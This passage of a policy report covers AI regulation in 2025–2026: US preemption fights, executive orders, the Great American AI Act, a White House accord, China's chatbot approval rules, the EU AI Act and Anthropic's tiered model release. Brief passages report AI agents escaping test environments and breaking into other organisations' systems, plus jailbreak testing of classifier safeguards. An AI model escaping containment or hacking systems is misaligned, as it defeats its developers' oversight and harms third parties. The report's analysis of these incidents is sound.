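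Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium with more exceptions, but Blackburn soon withdrew her support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had clearly lost. Still, the race argument failed in a chamber where most members thought the contest with China mattered, and federalism best explains why.

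Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats in the House, opposed this with the support of a large majority of its members. It argued that state laws were consumers' only protection. A letter released by the Office of Representative Matsui (2025) objected to both the plan and an executive order the White House was preparing. The provision stayed out of the bill.

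### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed the order. Its opening describes a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and says that American companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation". The order created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and said that states keeping those laws could lose some broadband money. It also called for a federal law overriding state laws that conflict with the administration's policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

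This order is the strongest case of the race argument shaping an official text. Trump had written the month before that China would easily catch up unless America had one federal standard, and the order gives the same reason. Many AI companies had also lobbied for preemption. Congress had twice declined to act, and public opinion was against preemption, so neither federalism nor the polls can explain why the president went ahead.

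The order affected frontier rules less than its language suggests. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order; that takes Congress or a court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and in May 2026 Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which adds the outside audits that California had dropped.

### Three years of preemption in exchange for audits

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and, in exchange, placed national safety duties on the largest developers.

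Those duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), each developer would publish a framework explaining whether its models posed a catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Each developer would also have to explain how it protected unreleased models from theft and what it would do if a model evaded oversight.

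The audits were the main addition to existing state requirements. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, each large developer would have a year from enactment to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor with a federal licence. The auditor would see unredacted documents and judge whether the company's precautions were adequate and whether it was following its own plan. It would repeat the assessment every six months. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could order extra audits after an incident. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

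Under the trade described in *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), CAISI's authorised budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year. States would keep their laws on how people use AI, along with general laws on civil rights, employment and privacy. They would lose rules such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office defended this by citing the burden on start-ups and open-source developers rather than China.

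The document also says that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Roll Call points out that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could help enforce the new national rules, but the states could no longer enforce their own versions or pass stricter ones.

In the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, warned that America could "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws. For frontier models, however, there were only three state laws, and they were fairly similar. New York and Illinois required incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so a company that met the stricter deadline would satisfy all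 three. State laws vary much more on chatbots, deepfakes and automated decisions, but the draft would have left most of those laws in place. It would therefore have done little about the problem Houchin described, and it would have added an audit that most states did not require.

### Why the trade failed

Many safety groups liked the audits but objected to preempting the states in exchange for them. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, supported the use of outside auditors and praised the draft's attention to loss of control, but said the draft did not justify preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one.

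Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from more than 130 organisations, argued that Congress could pass the useful parts separately at any time. That is true in principle, but Congress had not done so, and supporters of audits may in practice have had to choose between the trade and no federal audits.

Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that state legislators also objected, with more than 200 from 42 states joining a letter against preemption. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they argued that the draft would restrict them during a period of rapid technological change. The timing supports this complaint, because states would have lost their powers over development for 36 months, and up to 12 of those months could have passed before any company had to hire an auditor. However, the preemption was due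 to expire, while the audits had no stated end date.

Ted Lieu, a House Democrat from California, rejected the draft because it left out too many issues. He promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year, according to The Center Square's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes a protest letter to Trahan from a coalition of groups in Massachusetts, her home state. The unions for teachers and flight attendants gave the draft a "hard no".

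Some conservatives and companies disliked the bill too. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), the Texas Republican Chip Roy calls preemption a "non-starter", and the technology industry group NetChoice warns that audits could expose trade secrets. Industry had wanted preemption for years, but some of it did not want preemption that came with audits.

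In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states only from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. California's rule on training data would probably have survived. The bill would also let the Commerce Department restrict a model in an emergency. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need ongoing assessment by a licensed auditor. Smaller developers that had spent at least $1 billion would need only a yearly compliance check.

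Congress made slow progress on AI bills. Eleven left House committees during the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act again, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts the FRONTIER Act among three serious federal bills, none of which would override stronger state laws.

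| Proposal | What states could not regulate | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | AI models, AI systems and automated decisions | 10 years |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | The same, with more exceptions | 5 years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Development of AI models | 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | No end date in the summary |
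| Three bills of December 2026 | Nothing, where state law is stronger | – |

Supporters of preemption argued throughout that state laws would help China, yet the preemption proposals grew steadily narrower. The American lead over China also shrank during part of this period, which should have made the argument more persuasive. The race argument therefore can't explain why the proposals narrowed. Resistance from the states better explains the early retreats, and the last retreat followed an election that left Democrats with less need to bargain.

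### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

While Congress argued, the White House asked the companies for a promise. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

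1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

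The accord contains no penalties and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text allows that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and the signatories interpreted that possibility differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

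Both the accord and the Great American AI Act include outside audits, but the accord doesn't require auditors to have a government licence or impose fines on companies that ignore their findings. Two weeks earlier, ARI (2026) and other organisations had written to the Senate that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow, and that auditing must be mandatory.

But voluntary measures can start sooner. The president's task force on AI has told the companies to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and they have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. That is about three months after signing. The Great American AI Act allowed a year after enactment, and most of the SAFE AI Act, one of the December bills, would take effect only after 18 months. Hiring an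 auditor is much easier than acting on a critical audit, though, and nobody will know for some time whether the companies act on what the auditors find.

The accord fits the race argument because, as Gan notes, it sets no limit on how fast companies can develop AI. But companies that dislike regulation would choose a promise with no penalties whatever China was doing. The passage on hacking stems from disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had broken out of test environments. Those incidents are probably why the White House acted in September. At most, the race argument explains why it asked for so little.

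### What Trump said in autumn 2026

Trump's descriptions of the danger changed over the autumn. In mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later he praised AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", which implied that there was something to police. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

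Trump's position on legislation changed much less. On 19 November, after his party had lost both houses of Congress, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Over about two months, he went from denying the risk to accepting that someone should manage it, but his condition about China stayed the same. The race argument seems to have limited which rules he would consider, even after incidents and public worry had changed what he was willing to say.

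### After the November elections

Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. In local contests, voters in at least 38 jurisdictions approved bans or restrictions on data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises an article by the journalist Casey Newton. Newton also thinks that anger at the administration's support for the AI industry helped Democrats nationally. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, finds little sign that AI decided votes outside those local measures. A vote against a data centre may also reflect worries about electricity bills or noise, so it is poor evidence of what people think about testing frontier models.

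The result nevertheless changes what Congress can pass. Hashim's early count gave Democrats as many as 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. A strong AI law therefore probably needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Hashim expects a law in early 2027 with tough standards and mandatory testing, and thinks Trump might sign it. Trump's statement of 19 November, two weeks after that forecast, makes his signature look less likely.

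Most leading Democrats now want binding federal rules that leave stronger state laws in place, but some still use the race argument. In *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu says Congress should balance guardrails against innovation because of the race with China, and complains that Republican leaders have passed no guardrails.

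Republicans are more divided. Cruz and the White House favour light rules and a single national standard, while Roy opposes preemption. Senators Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have their own safety bills, including Kennedy's proposal for an AI "kill switch" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). One House Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, supports the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the December bills.

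The case for light rules now rests partly on Trump's power to veto stricter ones. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a bill has to be light enough for Trump to accept, and that such a bill could still address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Sacks's case depends more on how closely China trails the United States. A short lead is a strong reason to oppose slow licensing of every frontier model, but a weak reason to oppose audits or incident reports, which needn't delay a release.

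Supporters of stronger rules point to the summer's incidents and the limits of voluntary promises. In its letter to the Senate, ARI asks for mandatory standards written by the government, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Part of the industry has moved in the same direction. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release and rejects a race "without rules". Microsoft has some self-interest in this proposal, because the testing would fall mainly on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have stronger models. But in 2025 large technology companies were telling the White House that regulation could make America lose the race, and it is now harder for politicians to cite the industry as united against binding rules.

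## How China and the European Union have adjusted their rules

In August 2023, Chinese officials began examining chatbots before their public release. American opponents of AI regulation nonetheless often describe China as having no rules and Europe as heavily regulated. In a January 2025 post that Abiri quotes, David Sacks wrote that an executive order by President Joe Biden had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added, "Obviously not."

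### What a Chinese company has to do

China began regulating AI before ChatGPT came out. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to register them within ten working days of launch. In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. Seven agencies issued the final version in July, and it took effect on 15 August 2023.

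China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English from AGORA, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The measures therefore mostly regulate public release, although a company planning a public service also has duties during training, such as using data from lawful sources and getting consent to use personal information.

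The text says little about how the process works. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced it together from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. A company that wants to launch a public chatbot typically goes through these steps:

1. It registers its algorithm with the CAC. This part is largely a formality.
2. It tests the model and prepares a safety report, a user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
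3. It submits these documents in a second, more demanding filing and gives the provincial CAC office accounts for testing the model.
4. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
5. After approval, it launches the service. It must then remove illegal content and report it to the authorities.

No company formally fails, but a company can repeat the fourth step for a long time. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by the law firm partners and associates Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), reports that the double filing was still in place in 2026.

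The content rules require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". They ban material that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene or false. Companies must also try to prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property.

A technical standard adopted nationally in April 2025 turns these principles into tests. It asks for at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions and lists 31 types of risk, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which publishes guides to AI compliance. CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), expresses doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts, since Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. An earlier version, from February 2024 and also translated by CSET, includes guidance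 on answering questions about China's political system and history.

### What changed between draft and final text

Companies including Baidu and SenseTime commented on the April draft, and the final text was much easier for them to follow. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compare the two versions:

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
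| Security assessment | For every provider | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Research and internal use | Unclear | Exempt |
| Quality of training data | Ensure that it is true and accurate | Take effective measures to improve it |
| Illegal output | Keep the model from producing it again within three months | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it |
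| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension, and penalties under other laws |

Some of these changes matter less than they seem. The largest fine in the draft was only about $14,000, and the final text still allows fines under the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The narrower security assessment exempted few chatbots, because officials treat nearly every public one as able to influence opinion. Bit Wise heard that officials had even included some products meant only for businesses.

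China's government dropped technically unrealistic demands, such as guaranteed accuracy, while keeping its control over political content. Abiri attributes the softening to competition with the United States, but China's economy was also slumping in 2023. A government worried about unemployment might have made the same changes without a foreign rival.

China eased its rules further in 2024. The technical requirements let companies train on what users type unless a user opts out, whereas a draft had required permission first. The required numbers of keywords and test questions did not change, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.

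### Six months or a few weeks

Abiri's two figures for delay, about six months for Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, and weeks for most leading Chinese models, are hard to reconcile.

Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, according to The Star's *Baidu, SenseTime among first firms to win China AI approval* (2023). The new rules were in force for only the last 16 of those 168 days. For the other 152, the government was still writing the rules or had not yet brought them into force. Regulation delayed the release, but the delay came more from waiting for the rules than from the assessment they introduced.

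Baidu built Ernie Bot into its search engine and other products while it waited to open the chatbot to the public, according to Fox News. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes China's late start against ChatGPT to heavy state requirements. Baidu presented Ernie Bot three and a half months after ChatGPT's release and opened it to the public nine months after, so regulation can explain at most the last five and a half months, or about 60 percent of the gap.

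The evidence that approval takes "weeks" is also weak. Abiri cites the first approvals, which came about two weeks after the rules took effect, and the large number that followed. More than 40 models had approval by January 2024, and 302 services had registered by the end of that year, 238 of them during 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. But these totals don't show how long each service waited.

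A rough calculation shows that frequent approvals are compatible with long delays. In May 2024, the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models, of which about 45 percent had registered. Of the roughly 168 that hadn't, at most 60 came from academic institutions, which may never have wanted a public launch. If the other 108 had all been waiting, clearing the queue at the 2024 average of about 20 approvals a month would have taken more than five months. Many of them probably hadn't applied, so this isn't an estimate of the usual wait.

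The only direct estimates of how long filing takes come from companies that publish guides to the process. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026) gives three to six months for a company that has built or substantially changed its own model. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* gives up to 40 working days for the simpler algorithm filing. These companies may have a commercial interest in making the process look difficult, but they have less reason to invent a timetable that clients can check.

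The first approved companies, which had months to prepare, probably waited a few weeks under the new rules, while approval of a new developer's first model probably takes several months. An app built on a model that someone else has already registered needs only a local registration. Companies can train their next model while they wait for approval at home, and according to Bit Wise, some may launch abroad in the meantime.

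### The argument that China is lenient on purpose

By January 2024, China had licensed dozens of AI models and punished hardly anyone. The law professor Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that this leniency is strategic. In Zhang's view, Beijing mainly uses AI law to show companies, courts and local governments that it wants the industry to grow. The state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to hold them back.

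Zhang also cites a November 2023 ruling in which the Beijing Internet Court gave copyright protection to a picture that a person had made with an image generator. The judge later said such protection would encourage the use of AI. Zhang also points to AI laws in Shanghai and Shenzhen, which include special checks for high-risk systems but don't specify how to decide which systems are high-risk. Zhang thinks this approach gives Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones but makes accidents more likely.

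The argument is weakest on licensing. Lawyers told Zhang in December 2023 that many companies no longer needed a licence and only had to register with a local CAC office. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that officials were withholding registration until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's later interviews support Sheehan. The lawyers may have been describing apps built on approved models, which have a simpler procedure.

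In February 2024, after Zhang's research, the Guangzhou Internet Court also held an AI company liable, ruling that its image service had infringed copyright by producing pictures of the Japanese character Ultraman. The court awarded only 10,000 yuan, which is consistent with Zhang's view that the state doesn't want to hurt the industry.

Some of the strictness also helps Chinese companies. In early 2023, officials told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT through their platforms, and Apple later removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Baidu had to wait for approval, but it didn't have to compete openly with OpenAI while it waited. Foreign companies can get approval too, but according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025), the first in Beijing to get it was Mercedes-Benz in November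 2025, for an in-car assistant that uses a Chinese company's AI.

Zhang is therefore right about much of the economy but wrong about speech. China strictly controls what chatbots may say about politics but is fairly relaxed about copyright and commercial harm. Its rules barely cover the dangers that dominate the American debate, such as AI helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control. Officials can already test a model and block its launch, so they could add these dangers to their tests, though they would need very different expertise.

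### China's rules since 2025

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides recent Chinese AI policy into four periods:

- From 2017 to early 2020, the government invested heavily and regulated little.
- From 2020 to late 2022, it cracked down on technology companies.
- From 2022 to early 2025, it loosened controls to help companies catch up and the economy grow.
- Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, policy has been at a crossroads.

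In this account, the Chinese government tightens control when it thinks China is strong and loosens it when it thinks China is behind. If so, a narrower American lead might make it more willing to regulate, and chip controls that widen the lead might make it less willing. A few policy changes since 2017 are too little evidence to be sure.

China's rules have mostly become stricter since 2025. Since 1 September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and add identifying data to the file. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. They commit the state to supporting AI research and computing power and to monitoring AI risks more closely, and they raise the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The 2023 rules refer to this law for penalties, so AI companies now risk far larger fines than those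 removed from the draft.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that the planned legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Standards for development would be a significant change, because the 2023 rules do not cover most research. But the agency gave no timetable, and an AI law was already on the government's legislative plan in 2023.

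The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative publication. The essay doesn't bind companies, but it is some evidence that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously, which affects whether Beijing might accept a common rule.

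China is also trying to influence other countries' rules. It has led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 of them general and 49 for particular industries, according to *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. This count does not show how many companies use the standards. China and several other countries have also written a guideline on risks such as deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models. Zhang points out that China relies on the United Nations and standards bodies because it has no seat in groups such as the G7 and the OECD, where much of the other work on AI rules takes place.

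### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts uses of AI into four tiers by risk:

- **Unacceptable risk:** the Act bans uses such as social scoring and building face-recognition databases by collecting photos indiscriminately from the internet.
- **High risk:** companies may sell systems for purposes such as hiring, credit decisions, marking exams and policing, but must first assess the risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight.
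- **Limited risk:** people must be told that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
- **Minimal risk:** the Act adds no duties for most other systems, such as spam filters.

Under the EU's AI Act, most developers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The Act requires an outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside checks, such as many medical devices. PwC noted in 2023 that China also planned different rules for different types and grades of AI under its Interim Measures, but that officials had not published the categories.

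The Act treats general-purpose models separately from these tiers because nobody knows in advance how people will use them. Since 2 August 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk as defined in the Act.

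The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations at

6 × parameters × units of training text

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion units of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangers, reduce those it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model.

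### What Europe postponed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to delay and simplify parts of the Act. It wanted to make European companies more competitive, and the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were also late. Mario Draghi had called for a pause in the high-risk rules two months earlier. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on fixed dates:

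| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce the general-purpose rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

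The agreement also extends some of the relief for small companies to slightly larger ones. But it tightens the Act too, by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

Europe delayed its rules on high-risk uses of AI but kept its rules on frontier models. A government that mainly feared losing a race to build the best AI would probably have done the reverse. One explanation is that the high-risk rules affect thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, while most developers of frontier models are American, with France's Mistral an exception. Another is that the missing standards matter most for the high-risk rules.

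In February 2025, the Commission had already dropped a separate plan to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. It announced this the same week Vance criticised European regulation in Paris, but the official reason was that member states and the Parliament were unlikely to agree.

### The Commission's first investigations

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million. For banned uses of AI, the maximum is 7 percent or €35 million.

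The Commission may soon test these powers for the first time. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

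The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The exemption is meant to let companies experiment without regulatory paperwork. China has a similar exemption for research that doesn't reach the public.

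The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission has interpreted the systemic-risk duties as applying from the start of a model's main training run. The companies can reply that they never meant to test anything in the real world. If that argument succeeds, the Act will do little to regulate accidents inside a laboratory, even though the most capable models spend their first months there. If it fails, the Act will partly regulate how models are developed.

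### Japan, South Korea and Britain

Countries outside the competition between the United States and China have mostly chosen lighter rules. Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that promotes research and adoption. The law lets the government investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and give companies guidance, but it contains no fines.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, looks more like Europe's. It puts duties on "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring, requires labels on AI-generated content and sets safety duties for the largest models. The threshold for these safety duties is 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European one. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large company could treat this as a minor expense, so the law depends heavily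 on companies' willingness to cooperate.

Britain has relied on voluntary testing. Its AI Security Institute examines frontier models, often before release, by agreement with the companies. Ministers have delayed a broader AI bill. Abiri dates that decision to 2024 and says they feared that prescriptive rules would scare off investment. But the Guardian article Abiri cites is from June 2025, and its headline attributes the delay to plans for a more "comprehensive" bill.

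None of these governments can expect to lead frontier AI development alone, so the argument that moving a month faster might win the race hardly applies to them. They have more reason to worry that companies will invest elsewhere or delay releasing products in their markets. That concern can also weaken rules, but it would exist even without competition from China.

### Two common claims about China and Europe

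The table compares the main rules in each place. For Europe, it separates high-risk systems from general-purpose models, because the two face different checks and different rule changes.

| Rules | What is checked | When | By whom | Highest penalty | What was loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: public generative AI | Political and other content, training data, labels | Before and after release | CAC | Suspension; fines under other laws, up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law | Scope, accuracy duties and the draft's own fines |
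| EU: high-risk systems | Risks, data, records, human oversight | Before sale, then monitoring | Usually the developer; some outside bodies | 3% of revenue or €15 million | Start delayed by 12 to 16 months |
| EU: general-purpose models | Documentation and copyright; severe dangers for the largest models | Before and after release | The developer, with checks by the Commission | 3% of revenue or €15 million | No delay |
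| South Korea | High-impact uses, labels, safety of the largest models | Before and after release | Mainly the developer, under government supervision | 30 million won | No fines for at least a year |
| Japan | Cases of harm | After release | Government | None | Light from the start |
| Britain: frontier models | Dangerous capabilities | Often before release | AI Security Institute, by agreement | None | Broader bill delayed |

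China regulates AI, and its rule on public chatbots is stricter than Europe's in one important respect, because officials test the product before launch and can block it. But the tests concentrate on content, and China's rules barely touch models that companies use only internally, so they arguably neglect catastrophic risks. An American law on dangerous capabilities could therefore impose a burden that Chinese developers don't yet have. Chinese developers, however, have to train and filter their models to satisfy political censors, which American companies don't have to do.

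Europe promotes AI as well as regulating it. In February 2025, the Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres, though much of the money would have to come from private investors. Europe has also postponed its most burdensome rules and lets companies release frontier models without approval. The GDPR discouraged some American investment in European start-ups, but no company can have been fined yet under the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, because they don't apply until December 2027.

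## Release decisions of 2026: who got access to the strongest models, and who decided

American law doesn't require companies to get approval before releasing a frontier model, but the American public had to wait for one on three occasions between April and July 2026. Anthropic caused the first delay by holding back its own model. The Trump administration caused the other two, although it had promised that the government wouldn't hinder AI companies.

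### Anthropic's two tiers

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to release it to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large cyberattacks more likely that year. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company as saying that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws.

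Organisations got access to the model through Project Glasswing, whose members use it to fix weaknesses before attackers find them. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic had invited about 150 more by June.

Anthropic released the model in stages, starting with a few supervised users, and it alone decided who qualified. It later planned a programme that security organisations could apply to "in a more systematic manner", which suggests the first selection was fairly informal. A small security firm that Anthropic left out had no formal way to object, even if a large competitor had the model.

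Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. If a request appears to involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and admitted that some of those requests were harmless.

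Outside researchers had spent more than 1,000 hours testing the safeguards for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats them across a wide range of harmful tasks, and found none. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thought it probably could not rule out such attacks and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch. It kept the two tiers in September, putting Fable 5.1 on general sale while limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

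### The executive order of 2 June

A week before Fable's launch, Trump had signed an order on advanced AI, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with three parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark, whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
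2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Section 3(c) bars the use of these provisions to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, and another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that is dangerous mainly in biology might not be designated.

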